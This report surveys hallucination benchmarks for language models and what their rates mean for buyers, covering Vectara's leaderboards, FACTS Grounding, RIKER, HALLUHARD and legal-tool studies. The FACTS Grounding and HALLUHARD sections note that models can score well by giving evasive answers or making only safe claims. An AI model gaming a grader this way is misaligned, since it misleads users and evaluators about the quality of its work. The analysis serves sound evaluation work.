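Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinated. Refusals don't affect this rate, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized. A model that declines 5% of the articles and hallucinates in 5% of its summaries has a published rate of 5%, although it produced an acceptable summary for only about 90% of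 the articles.

In the first results, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex ones. (Vectara classes a manual on how a processor's pins control its startup as complex and a personal essay on panic attacks as simple.) A company that summarizes long technical contracts should therefore expect a higher error rate than the model's overall figure.

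Newer models still don't consistently do better. On October 22, 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was below all four at 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience has a different denominator, so it isn't comparable.)

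Chance can't explain a gap of five points, because with 7,700 articles the standard error of a rate near 10% is about 0.3 points. The length of the summaries might explain some of the gap.

### What one wrong claim does to a summary

A summary with one unsupported claim is a faulty summary, however many of its other claims are right. If each of a summary's *n* claims has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of faulty summaries is

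$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With ten claims per summary and a 1% error rate per claim, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table gives other cases.

| Claims that are wrong | Faulty summaries with 10 claims each | With 30 claims | With 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 92.3% |

Errors often come in clusters, for instance when a model misreads a table and gets every figure from it wrong. Suppose 100 summaries have ten claims each, and ten of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The share of faulty summaries is 1% if all ten errors are in the same summary and 10% if each is in a different one. The formula, which assumes independent errors, gives 9.6%, close to the top of that range, so clustering would normally make the actual share lower.

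Readers can also estimate the share of wrong claims from the share of faulty summaries, but only if they know how many claims each summary contains. If 10% of summaries are faulty, about 1% of claims are wrong when each summary has 10 claims, and about 0.35% when each has 30.

A model that writes more will therefore have a higher hallucination rate even if it gets the same share of its claims wrong. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon both got 0.7% of their claims wrong, but the first wrote 10 claims per summary and the second wrote 18. Their rates would be about 7% and 12%, close to the published ones. These claim counts are invented, and the real explanation may be different. But Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, and a buyer should check it before concluding that the older model makes fewer errors per claim. Length may also partly explain why longer articles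 have higher rates, because the 20% limit allows longer summaries of them.

HHEM complicates this slightly. It gives one score to the whole summary, so it may pass a long summary that contains one small error.

### How reliable Vectara's checker is

The most detailed criticism of HHEM comes from ten researchers, nine of whom worked at Vectara, its developer, at the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested HHEM on four sets of summaries that people had already checked. They used HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version with 110 million parameters, which scored summaries for the older leaderboard.

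When HHEM judged whole summaries, as it does for the leaderboard, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o reached only 77.4%, even with the best instructions tested. HHEM scored lowest on a set called FaithBench, at 52.6%, but this comparison is a little unfair because the set consists of articles whose summaries several checkers, including HHEM, had disagreed about.

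*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports a worse result on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated texts that ChatGPT generated. HHEM caught 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries and accepted 79.4% of the faithful ones. A leaderboard with those error rates would barely separate a model that never hallucinated, with a published rate of 20.6%, from one that hallucinated in a tenth of its summaries, with a rate of 21.8%. HHEM can't be this inaccurate on Vectara's own articles, though, because it rejected only 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

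The current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be more accurate than the free one, but Vectara's announcement doesn't include accuracy figures for it. The larger number of articles doesn't correct for the checker's mistakes. If a checker misses half of the faulty summaries and makes no other mistakes, the published error rate will be half the true one.

Vectara also sells the checker. Its announcement ends by recommending HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations to readers who need to reduce them. High hallucination rates on the leaderboard are good advertising for both products. A buyer should therefore treat the figures as a vendor's measurements, although this commercial interest doesn't make them wrong and Vectara's staff published the checker's weaknesses.

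### FaithJudge, a judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues proposed a different checker, FaithJudge, which shows a large language model how people judged similar summaries. It relies on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. People marked the hallucinations in these 750 summaries and sorted them into three kinds: unwanted ones, which contradict the article or have no support; benign ones, which aren't in the article but agree with general knowledge; and questionable ones, which are unclear.

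FaithJudge uses OpenAI's o3-mini to judge summaries. For each one, the model receives other summaries of the same article with the errors already marked, so it can look for the mistakes other models made. In a test, it judged each summary with the other nine as examples. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and accepted 176 of the 203 with none, for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8%. FaithJudge was less consistent on the 84 summaries with benign hallucinations, accepting 50 and rejecting 34.

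FaithJudge also ranked the models more like people did. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, while the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. FaithJudge had an advantage in this comparison because it judged the same articles as the people did, while the leaderboard used a much larger set.

FaithJudge needs documents with summaries in which people have already marked errors. To use it on new contracts, a company would first have to pay someone to check several summaries of each one, which is the work the company wants to avoid. FaithJudge is more useful for comparing models on a fixed set of documents.

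Vectara runs a second leaderboard on this basis, with more tasks from RAGTruth, another annotated collection. Each model produces 511 responses, and any that don't properly attempt the task count as hallucinated. The table gives early results for three models, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench articles | 25% | 40% | 44% |
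| Summaries of RAGTruth articles | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| Answers to questions from passages | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Descriptions of a business from its Yelp data | 4% | 20% | 51% |
| All 511 responses | 8% | 16% | 28% |

Gemini's error rate ranges from 1% to 25% across tasks, with the same judge, so the choice of task can matter more than the choice of model. All these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the test leaves out easy material. It uses FaithBench articles on which the checkers had disagreed and RAGTruth sources on which at least one model had already made an error.

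The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues used three models to judge the responses of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its rate was 6.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash itself as the judge, 10.2% with o3-mini and 13.9% with Llama 4 Maverick.

Vectara's two leaderboards can disagree about which model is better. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports FaithJudge error rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.94% for GPT-4.1. On the HHEM leaderboard in October 2026, GPT-4.1 had the lower rate, at 5.6% against 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboards use different documents, tasks and checkers, so neither ranking refutes the other.

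### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

Researchers at Google dealt with unreliable judges by using several. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write 1,719 requests about web documents in fields such as finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. These included questions and requests for summaries or rewrites. The researchers published 860 of the requests and kept the rest private.

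The documents have up to 32,000 tokens but average 2,500, so most are only a few pages long. The test also excludes requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This makes it easier than much professional work in the same fields.

The scoring, however, is strict. A response counts as accurate only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support, so a long answer with one unsupported detail fails. In the first version, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged each response. The score is the average of the share of responses each judge accepted. One reason for using three judges is that models tend to favor their own output.

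Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on about 400 responses that people had labeled. With the best instructions for each judge, they accepted 32% to 56% of the responses labeled unsupported and rejected 5% to 17% of those labeled supported. The next table applies these error rates to 100 responses, 85 of them fully supported.

| Judge | Unsupported responses accepted | Supported responses rejected | Score out of 100 (true score 85) |
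|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 75 |
| Average of the three | | | 82 |

The average is only three points from the true score here because the judges err in different directions. But Gemini would have accepted more than half of the bad responses, so its verdict on any single response is unreliable. The average would also be less accurate for a much better or worse model. If all 100 responses were fully supported, for example, it would be only about 89.

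A model could score well on a test like this by saying very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the annual report but gives no reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, even if nothing in it is false.

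*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version, which works the same way except that it uses two different judges and a revised prompt. Evasive answers still count as inaccurate. Changing the judge can move a score by several points, so a difference in scores between the first and second versions is not reliable evidence of a change in the models.

### RIKER: questions with no answer in the documents

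*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids judges by generating documents from known answers. It uses a method called RIKER, which first fills a database with invented people, companies and facts. Ordinary software then inserts these facts into document templates and writes questions about them. Because the database holds every correct answer, a program can mark the replies. New documents are easy to generate, so a developer can't gain much by training on old ones.

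Some questions ask for a fact in one document, and others require the model to count, add up or compare facts across several. Trap questions ask about someone or something that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. With a real contract, a trap question might ask about the liability cap when there is none. The only correct response to a trap question is to say that the information isn't there, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions on which the model fails to do this.

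Roig tested 35 models whose weights anyone can download, using sets of documents totaling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings. Some of the fabrication rates are below, and each is the model's lowest across the four settings at that length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
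| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5's 1.19% was the lowest rate of any model. Only seven of the 35 models were below 10% at the shortest length, and the median was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested were above 10%, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens weren't among them because they can't take inputs that long. The best rate rose from 3.19% to 10.25%, but those two rates therefore come from different models. Qwen3 Next, which Roig tested at all three lengths, rose by only about three points. GLM 4.6 is a better reason to worry about long inputs, since it went from being one of the best models to failing most of the trap questions.

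A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 90% and 91% of questions about a single document, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions and GLM 4.5 Air to 3.4%. Model size was also a poor guide to fabrication, as the table's two Llama models did worse than several much smaller ones. Roig suggests that some developers train their models to resist fabrication.

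These rates are easy to misread because they cover only questions that the documents don't answer. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions about a set of contracts, and the contracts don't answer 50 of them. A model with the median rate of 25% would fabricate 12 or 13 answers, just over 1% of all the questions. GLM 4.5 would fabricate fewer than one. But it also got 2.3% of the single-document questions wrong, and at that rate it would get about 22 of the other 950 wrong. For a buyer of a system like this, ordinary mistakes are a bigger concern than fabrication.

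Questions that require combining documents are harder still. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 82% of the single-document questions but only 61% of the multi-document ones. A company that wants a system to add up its liabilities across 40 contracts should test the system on that task.

Real documents are probably harder to read than RIKER's. Its templates produce clean English text in a regular format, whereas real files include scans, amendments and clauses that contradict each other. Roig tested no closed models, such as Claude, Gemini or the GPT series, and ran the tests around Christmas 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Nobody has reproduced the results with a different method. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. However, the simple scoring leaves less room for bias than a judge would, and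 Roig planned to publish the documents and raw replies.

### Temperature and other settings

The four settings in Roig's study are temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Developers often use zero for factual work, a practice Roig questions.

The evidence that temperatures above zero reduce fabrication is weaker than Roig suggests. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above zero. But Roig tried three such temperatures (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), so if temperature made no difference, one of them would have the lowest rate in about 68 of the 90. Temperature zero had the lowest rate in 42, nearly twice as many as expected by chance, and it gave the best overall accuracy in 54. The differences were mostly small. At 32,000 tokens, a model's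 overall accuracy typically differed by about two points between its best and worst temperatures.

A better argument against a temperature of zero applies to very long inputs, where models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the output limit. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at zero and 2% at 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did it in 2.6% and 0.05% at the same temperatures. At zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so it can't escape a loop once repetition becomes the most probable continuation. Roig recommends 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. For short documents, where loops are rare, zero still seems a sensible default.

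Hardware made little difference, with one exception. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 running on AMD chips fabricated 14.4% of its answers to trap questions at most temperatures, compared with 6.4% to 8.4% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects the cause was a different version of the software running the model, not the chips. An accuracy commitment that specifies only the model would not cover a software change like this.

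### Data analysis, where hallucinations seemed rare

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucinations were "extremely rare" when agents explored databases, although such agents have more freedom than models that answer questions and so might seem likely to invent more. However, the paper uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense.

The DDR-Bench test covers 100 hospital patients, 91 people with wearable sensors and 100 American companies. The agent receives no question, only an instruction to analyze a particular patient, person or company. It queries the database and runs calculations until it decides to stop, then reports what it found. The researchers prepared a checklist of 2,058 facts, mostly from text that the agent never saw, such as doctors' notes and the written parts of annual reports. More than 50 experts helped confirm that an agent could work out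 each fact from the data.

A hallucination here is a correct finding that the agent remembered from training after doing little useful work with the database. For example, it would be a hallucination if the agent recalled that a company had sold a division but found no sign of this in the accounts. It would not be one if the agent misread the accounts and reported that revenue had fallen when it had risen, because that finding is false.

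DDR-Bench's main score is the share of checklist facts that the agent's findings support. False findings mostly don't affect this score either, so an agent could do well while reporting a good deal that was wrong. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 47.7%, which measures how much it discovered but gives little idea of how often it was mistaken.

The result is still mildly reassuring about the risk that an agent will ignore a company's data and repeat what it learned in training. But the researchers had anonymized the data and renamed the columns, which probably made it harder for a model to recognize the company.

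### Why the rates can't be ranked against each other

These tests differ in what they count, how much text they supply and how hard they make the task.

| Test | The score is a share of | Length of the material | Difficulty | Effect of declining or evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM leaderboard | Summaries written | Articles of up to 32,000 tokens | Half simple and half complex | Left out of the rate |
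| FaithJudge | All 511 responses | Articles, short passages and business data | Chosen because models or checkers had trouble | Counts as an error |
| FACTS Grounding | All responses | Average 2,500 tokens, maximum 32,000 | No expert knowledge or complex reasoning | Counts as an error |
| RIKER (fabrication rate) | Trap questions | 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | Every question is a trap, but the documents are tidy | Declining is the correct answer |
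| DDR-Bench (main score) | Facts on a checklist | Databases with thousands to millions of records | Open-ended, with no question | Leaves facts undiscovered |

The differences in the last column alone can change which model looks best. A very cautious model would do well on RIKER's trap questions and badly on FACTS Grounding. It would do neither well nor badly on Vectara's leaderboard, which reports refusals only in a separate figure.

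A buyer should start from the test that most resembles the intended use. Vectara's is the closest to summarizing one long contract, and the buyer can use the formula above to estimate an error rate per claim. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policies is closer to RIKER, because employees will sometimes ask about things that the policies don't cover. The buyer should find out how often they do so before comparing fabrication rates. If one question in a hundred is of this kind, a model that fabricates answers to half of them will invent an answer to only one question in 200.

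## Measured error rates in legal, medical and other professional work

Lawyers, doctors and researchers often ask a question without supplying a document, so the system has to find or recall the right case, guideline or paper before it can answer. They also tend to produce documents that somebody signs, in which one serious mistake can outweigh everything that is right. Testers have reported errors in anywhere from 0.2% of sentences to 97% of claims in such work, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and how hard their questions were.

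### How HALLUHARD works

HALLUHARD, published in February 2026, is the broadest of these tests. Fan and colleagues built it because older tests had become too easy. Models with web search could answer nearly all of SimpleQA. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models could reduce errors to about 1% of claims even without searching. HALLUHARD therefore asks about subjects where mistakes have serious consequences and the details are rare online.

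| Subject | Opening questions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | An earlier Stanford study, plus 50 new questions modeled on California bar exams |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with over 1,000 |
| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines available before 2023, such as those of NICE, the body that issues them in England |
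| Coding | 200 | Requests for help in Python, Scala, R and Elixir |

In one medical question, the tested model must explain how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, with examples of their targets, according to authoritative guidelines. After the model replies, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

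To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and drew five claims at random from each answer. That gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. An automated judge searches for the cited source in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. It checks whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether the source contains the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

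Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains an invented package, import or function. The coding rate is therefore a share of answers, while the rates for law, research and medicine are shares of claims. The published average still weights all four rates equally.

### Rates with and without web search

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
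|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations tested. Fan and colleagues tested only GPT and Claude models with search. They left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open models had no built-in search.

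Search halved Opus's average error rate, but Opus did slightly worse with search in coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it in law. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance with about 1,500 claims in law and 600 answers in coding, so the safest reading is that search made no clear difference in either case.

Larger and newer models generally did better. Without search, the average fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well score lower.

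Reasoning before answering helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning produces longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. But the rate is measured per claim, so length alone can't raise it. If their explanation is right, the added claims must be wrong more often than the rest.

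Error rates in law, research and medicine also rose as the conversation went on, probably because later answers built on the model's earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. A user who finds a false reference may therefore do better to start a new conversation. In coding, error rates fell because the follow-up questions tended to narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

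### Real papers that don't contain the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues published the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both ways.

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Claim not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

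Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed 65% of the content failures for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking. In percentage points, content failures fell at least as much as reference failures, because they were much more common to begin with. Most of the remaining failures cite real papers that don't contain the claim. A reviewer who checked only that each reference was real would catch about 24% of the hallucinated research claims from Opus with search, and about 12% of those from GPT-5.2-thinking.

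Part of this is a limitation of the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from their search results, so the models had to describe those papers without reading them in full. A system that can open PDFs might do much better.

Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this difference likely explains the gap in content failures. If so, some of Opus's lead comes from citing pages it could read, though many specialists would still want the original paper.

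### How far to trust HALLUHARD's rates

The 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, because the test deliberately asks about obscure details. The rates also leave out every claim without a citation, so a model that cites a source only when its confidence is high will appear more accurate than one that attempts to cite everything.

Drawing five claims from each answer stops long answers from dominating the result. Fan and colleagues say it also reduces the advantage of saying little. That seems only partly true, because a model can still lower its rate by making a few safe claims. The sampling also makes it easy to forget how errors add up for a reader. If 30% of claims were hallucinated and the errors were independent, 83% of answers with five claims would contain at least one hallucination.

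The evidence that the judge is accurate is limited to about 120 research claims, which two postgraduate students checked by hand. The judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. Another judge, an OpenAI model with web search, agreed with the students on 84.9% of content verdicts, about four claims fewer than the first judge. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts in law or medicine for this comparison.

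A judge that disagrees with people on 12% of content verdicts could be far off on the overall error rate. Opus's measured rate of 29.6% on research questions would fall to about 18% if every disagreement were a false alarm, and rise to about 42% if every one were a missed error. The true rate is probably in between, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, at least where the gaps are large.

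Fan and colleagues also tested when models guess. They asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure papers and artworks and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain when the item didn't exist, and more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but little known. A plausible reason is that the training data contains traces of real items, enough to trigger a guess. This is a problem for professional users because they mostly ask about real things that few people have written about, which are a harder test than the fake court case a vendor might use to demonstrate its product.

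### What the medical rates measure

Medicine was among the worst subjects for models without search. These 15 configurations hallucinated between 72.7% and 95.7% of their medical claims, compared with 33.5% to 77.3% of their legal claims. Case names and exam topics appear in many places online, whereas the details of a clinical guideline may appear only in the guideline itself. Search helped Opus most in medicine, where it cut the hallucination rate by 56 percentage points.

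A hallucinated medical claim can still be good advice. If a model gives the right dose of a drug but cites the wrong guideline, HALLUHARD counts the claim as hallucinated, just as it would an invented dose. The wrong citation wastes a doctor's time, whereas the invented dose could injure a patient. The benchmark has no severity ratings, so its rates can't show how often an answer would be dangerous. Harmful advice can also pass its check by accurately reporting a guideline that a newer one has replaced, so a hospital should have somebody confirm that the cited guideline is still in force.

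These rates are also a poor guide to clinical summaries, such as the hospital notes that Pieces's software writes. Such software already has the patient's record and doesn't have to find a guideline, so its task is more like summarizing a contract. A useful test would have clinicians check each statement against the record, look for important omissions and rate the possible harm of each error. They would also do this for notes written by doctors, without knowing which notes were which. Without that comparison, a hospital couldn't tell whether the software is worse than current practice.

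### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Most of HALLUHARD's legal questions come from the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). It tested Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product advertised as having hallucination-free citations, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three fetch legal documents before answering. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that this "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the Westlaw product.

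The vendors had published no measurements to support their claims, and they used "hallucination" in different senses. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any plausible answer that was completely false.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a mistaken idea of the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves.

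An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support a key statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply or cited nothing for its key statements. A true, properly cited answer counted as accurate even if it covered only part of the question, which raised the tools' accuracy rates. The last column below is calculated from the others.

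| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

(The published figures for Ask Practical Law AI add up to only 98%.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI often could not answer, because it could draw only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and when it did give a complete answer, it was wrong nearly half the time. Of the three tools, Lexis+ AI would clearly have served a lawyer best.

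Westlaw's error rate is high partly because its answers are long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers, 44% of Westlaw's were faulty, compared with 21% of Lexis+ AI's. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its complete answers would have been faulty, so length explains less than half of the gap.

GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three products. The comparison may slightly overstate the products' advantage, however, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" but gave the products no such instruction. They wanted GPT-4 to make firm statements and cite cases, as the products did, but the instruction also discouraged it from expressing uncertainty.

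### Mistakes that only a lawyer would notice

Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. It also cited a Missouri case for a law against sleeping on state land without mentioning that the court had struck down the law in that case. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

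Other answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided, or confused a party's argument with the court's ruling. Software that looks up citations would miss nearly all of these errors. In one answer, Lexis+ AI cited an abortion case that had not been overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch the error, a reader would have to check whether *Casey* was still good law, as well as the case cited.

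Grading answers like these takes judgment. Another grader independently labeled 48 of them and reached the same verdict on 85.4%, disagreeing on seven. At that rate of disagreement, a gap of a few points between two products would mean little, but the gap between 17% and 33% is too large to dismiss.

These rates are now of historical interest because they describe the products as they were in spring 2024. They are also easy to confuse with HALLUHARD's. Westlaw's tool and Opus 4.5 with search both have a 33% rate in law, but Westlaw's is a share of answers and Opus's is a share of claims.

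Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes another independent test, in which the evaluation company Vals AI compared five legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks. The top tool came from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. The test is valuable because it includes a human baseline, which few tests of professional work have. But it ranks tools by overall performance, so the top tool may not have the fewest hallucinations.

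### A vendor's rate per sentence

Harvey has published much lower hallucination rates than the Stanford researchers found, but it measures them as a share of sentences. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* gives these results for Harvey's own product and three general-purpose ones. The last column assumes that each answer has 30 sentences and that errors are independent.

| Product | Sentences | Hallucination rate per sentence | Answers of 30 sentences with an error |
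|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Assistant | 1,688 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Claude | 1,140 | 0.7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 1,176 | 1.3% | 32% |
| Gemini | 1,067 | 1.9% | 44% |

A rate of 1.9% could still mean that more than two in five long answers contain an error. Comparing it with Westlaw's 33% doesn't show which system is better, because the tasks were different.

Harvey's 0.2% corresponds to three or four sentences with errors, so one more would change it noticeably. Its product also wrote about 50% more sentences than the others, which lowers the rate per sentence if the extra ones are unlikely to contain errors. That can't account for its lead, because Claude wrote fewer sentences and still had about eight with errors, a rate of 0.7%. But Harvey chose the tasks and measured its own product, so a buyer should ask for the same test on the buyer's own documents.

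### Finished legal work

Harvey also designed the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which grades complete pieces of work. Harvey gives an AI agent a fixed set of files for a client's case and asks it to produce a document that a lawyer could review. Experts write criteria for the document's facts, analysis and format.

LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a fictional example, the $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent has to read eight important contracts and related papers, find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the files.

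Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, runs its own version of Harvey LAB on 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports that, in Harvey's studies with legal professionals, hallucinations were a major factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. The current version therefore also checks each document against the task's files. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, sets the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. Three models, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, grade the work, and the score is the average share of them that found every criterion met.

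The table shows some of the results in early December 2026.

| Model (effort setting) | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
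| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

### What the LAB-AA scores show about hallucination

Astra for Law had the best score, 20.8%. It produced about 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or roughly one in every 33 documents, so hallucinations can explain only about three of the 79 points it missed. Nearly all the rest must come from criteria that its work didn't meet.

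A model that meets most criteria can still fail most tasks if passing requires meeting every one. With 57 independent criteria per task and a 94.4% chance of meeting each, a model would pass about 4% of its tasks (0.944⁵⁷). Astra for Law has a higher pass rate, probably because its misses are concentrated in the harder tasks and some tasks have fewer criteria.

Two models with similar scores can have very different hallucination rates. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort score 8.9% and 8.1%, but Muse Spark has about 50 times as many material hallucinations. Muse Spark also meets the largest share of criteria among the 15 leading entries. On a task with 57 criteria, it would typically miss two or three and add one or two misleading statements, while Astra would miss five or six and add almost none.

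Which draft is more useful depends on who reviews it. A reviewer can find a false statement by checking what is on the page, but may have to reread the contracts to find a missing issue. A lawyer who knows the files well might prefer Muse Spark's fuller draft. Astra's is much safer for someone who would send the document out after a light check, though a score of 8.1% suggests that nobody should do that with either draft.

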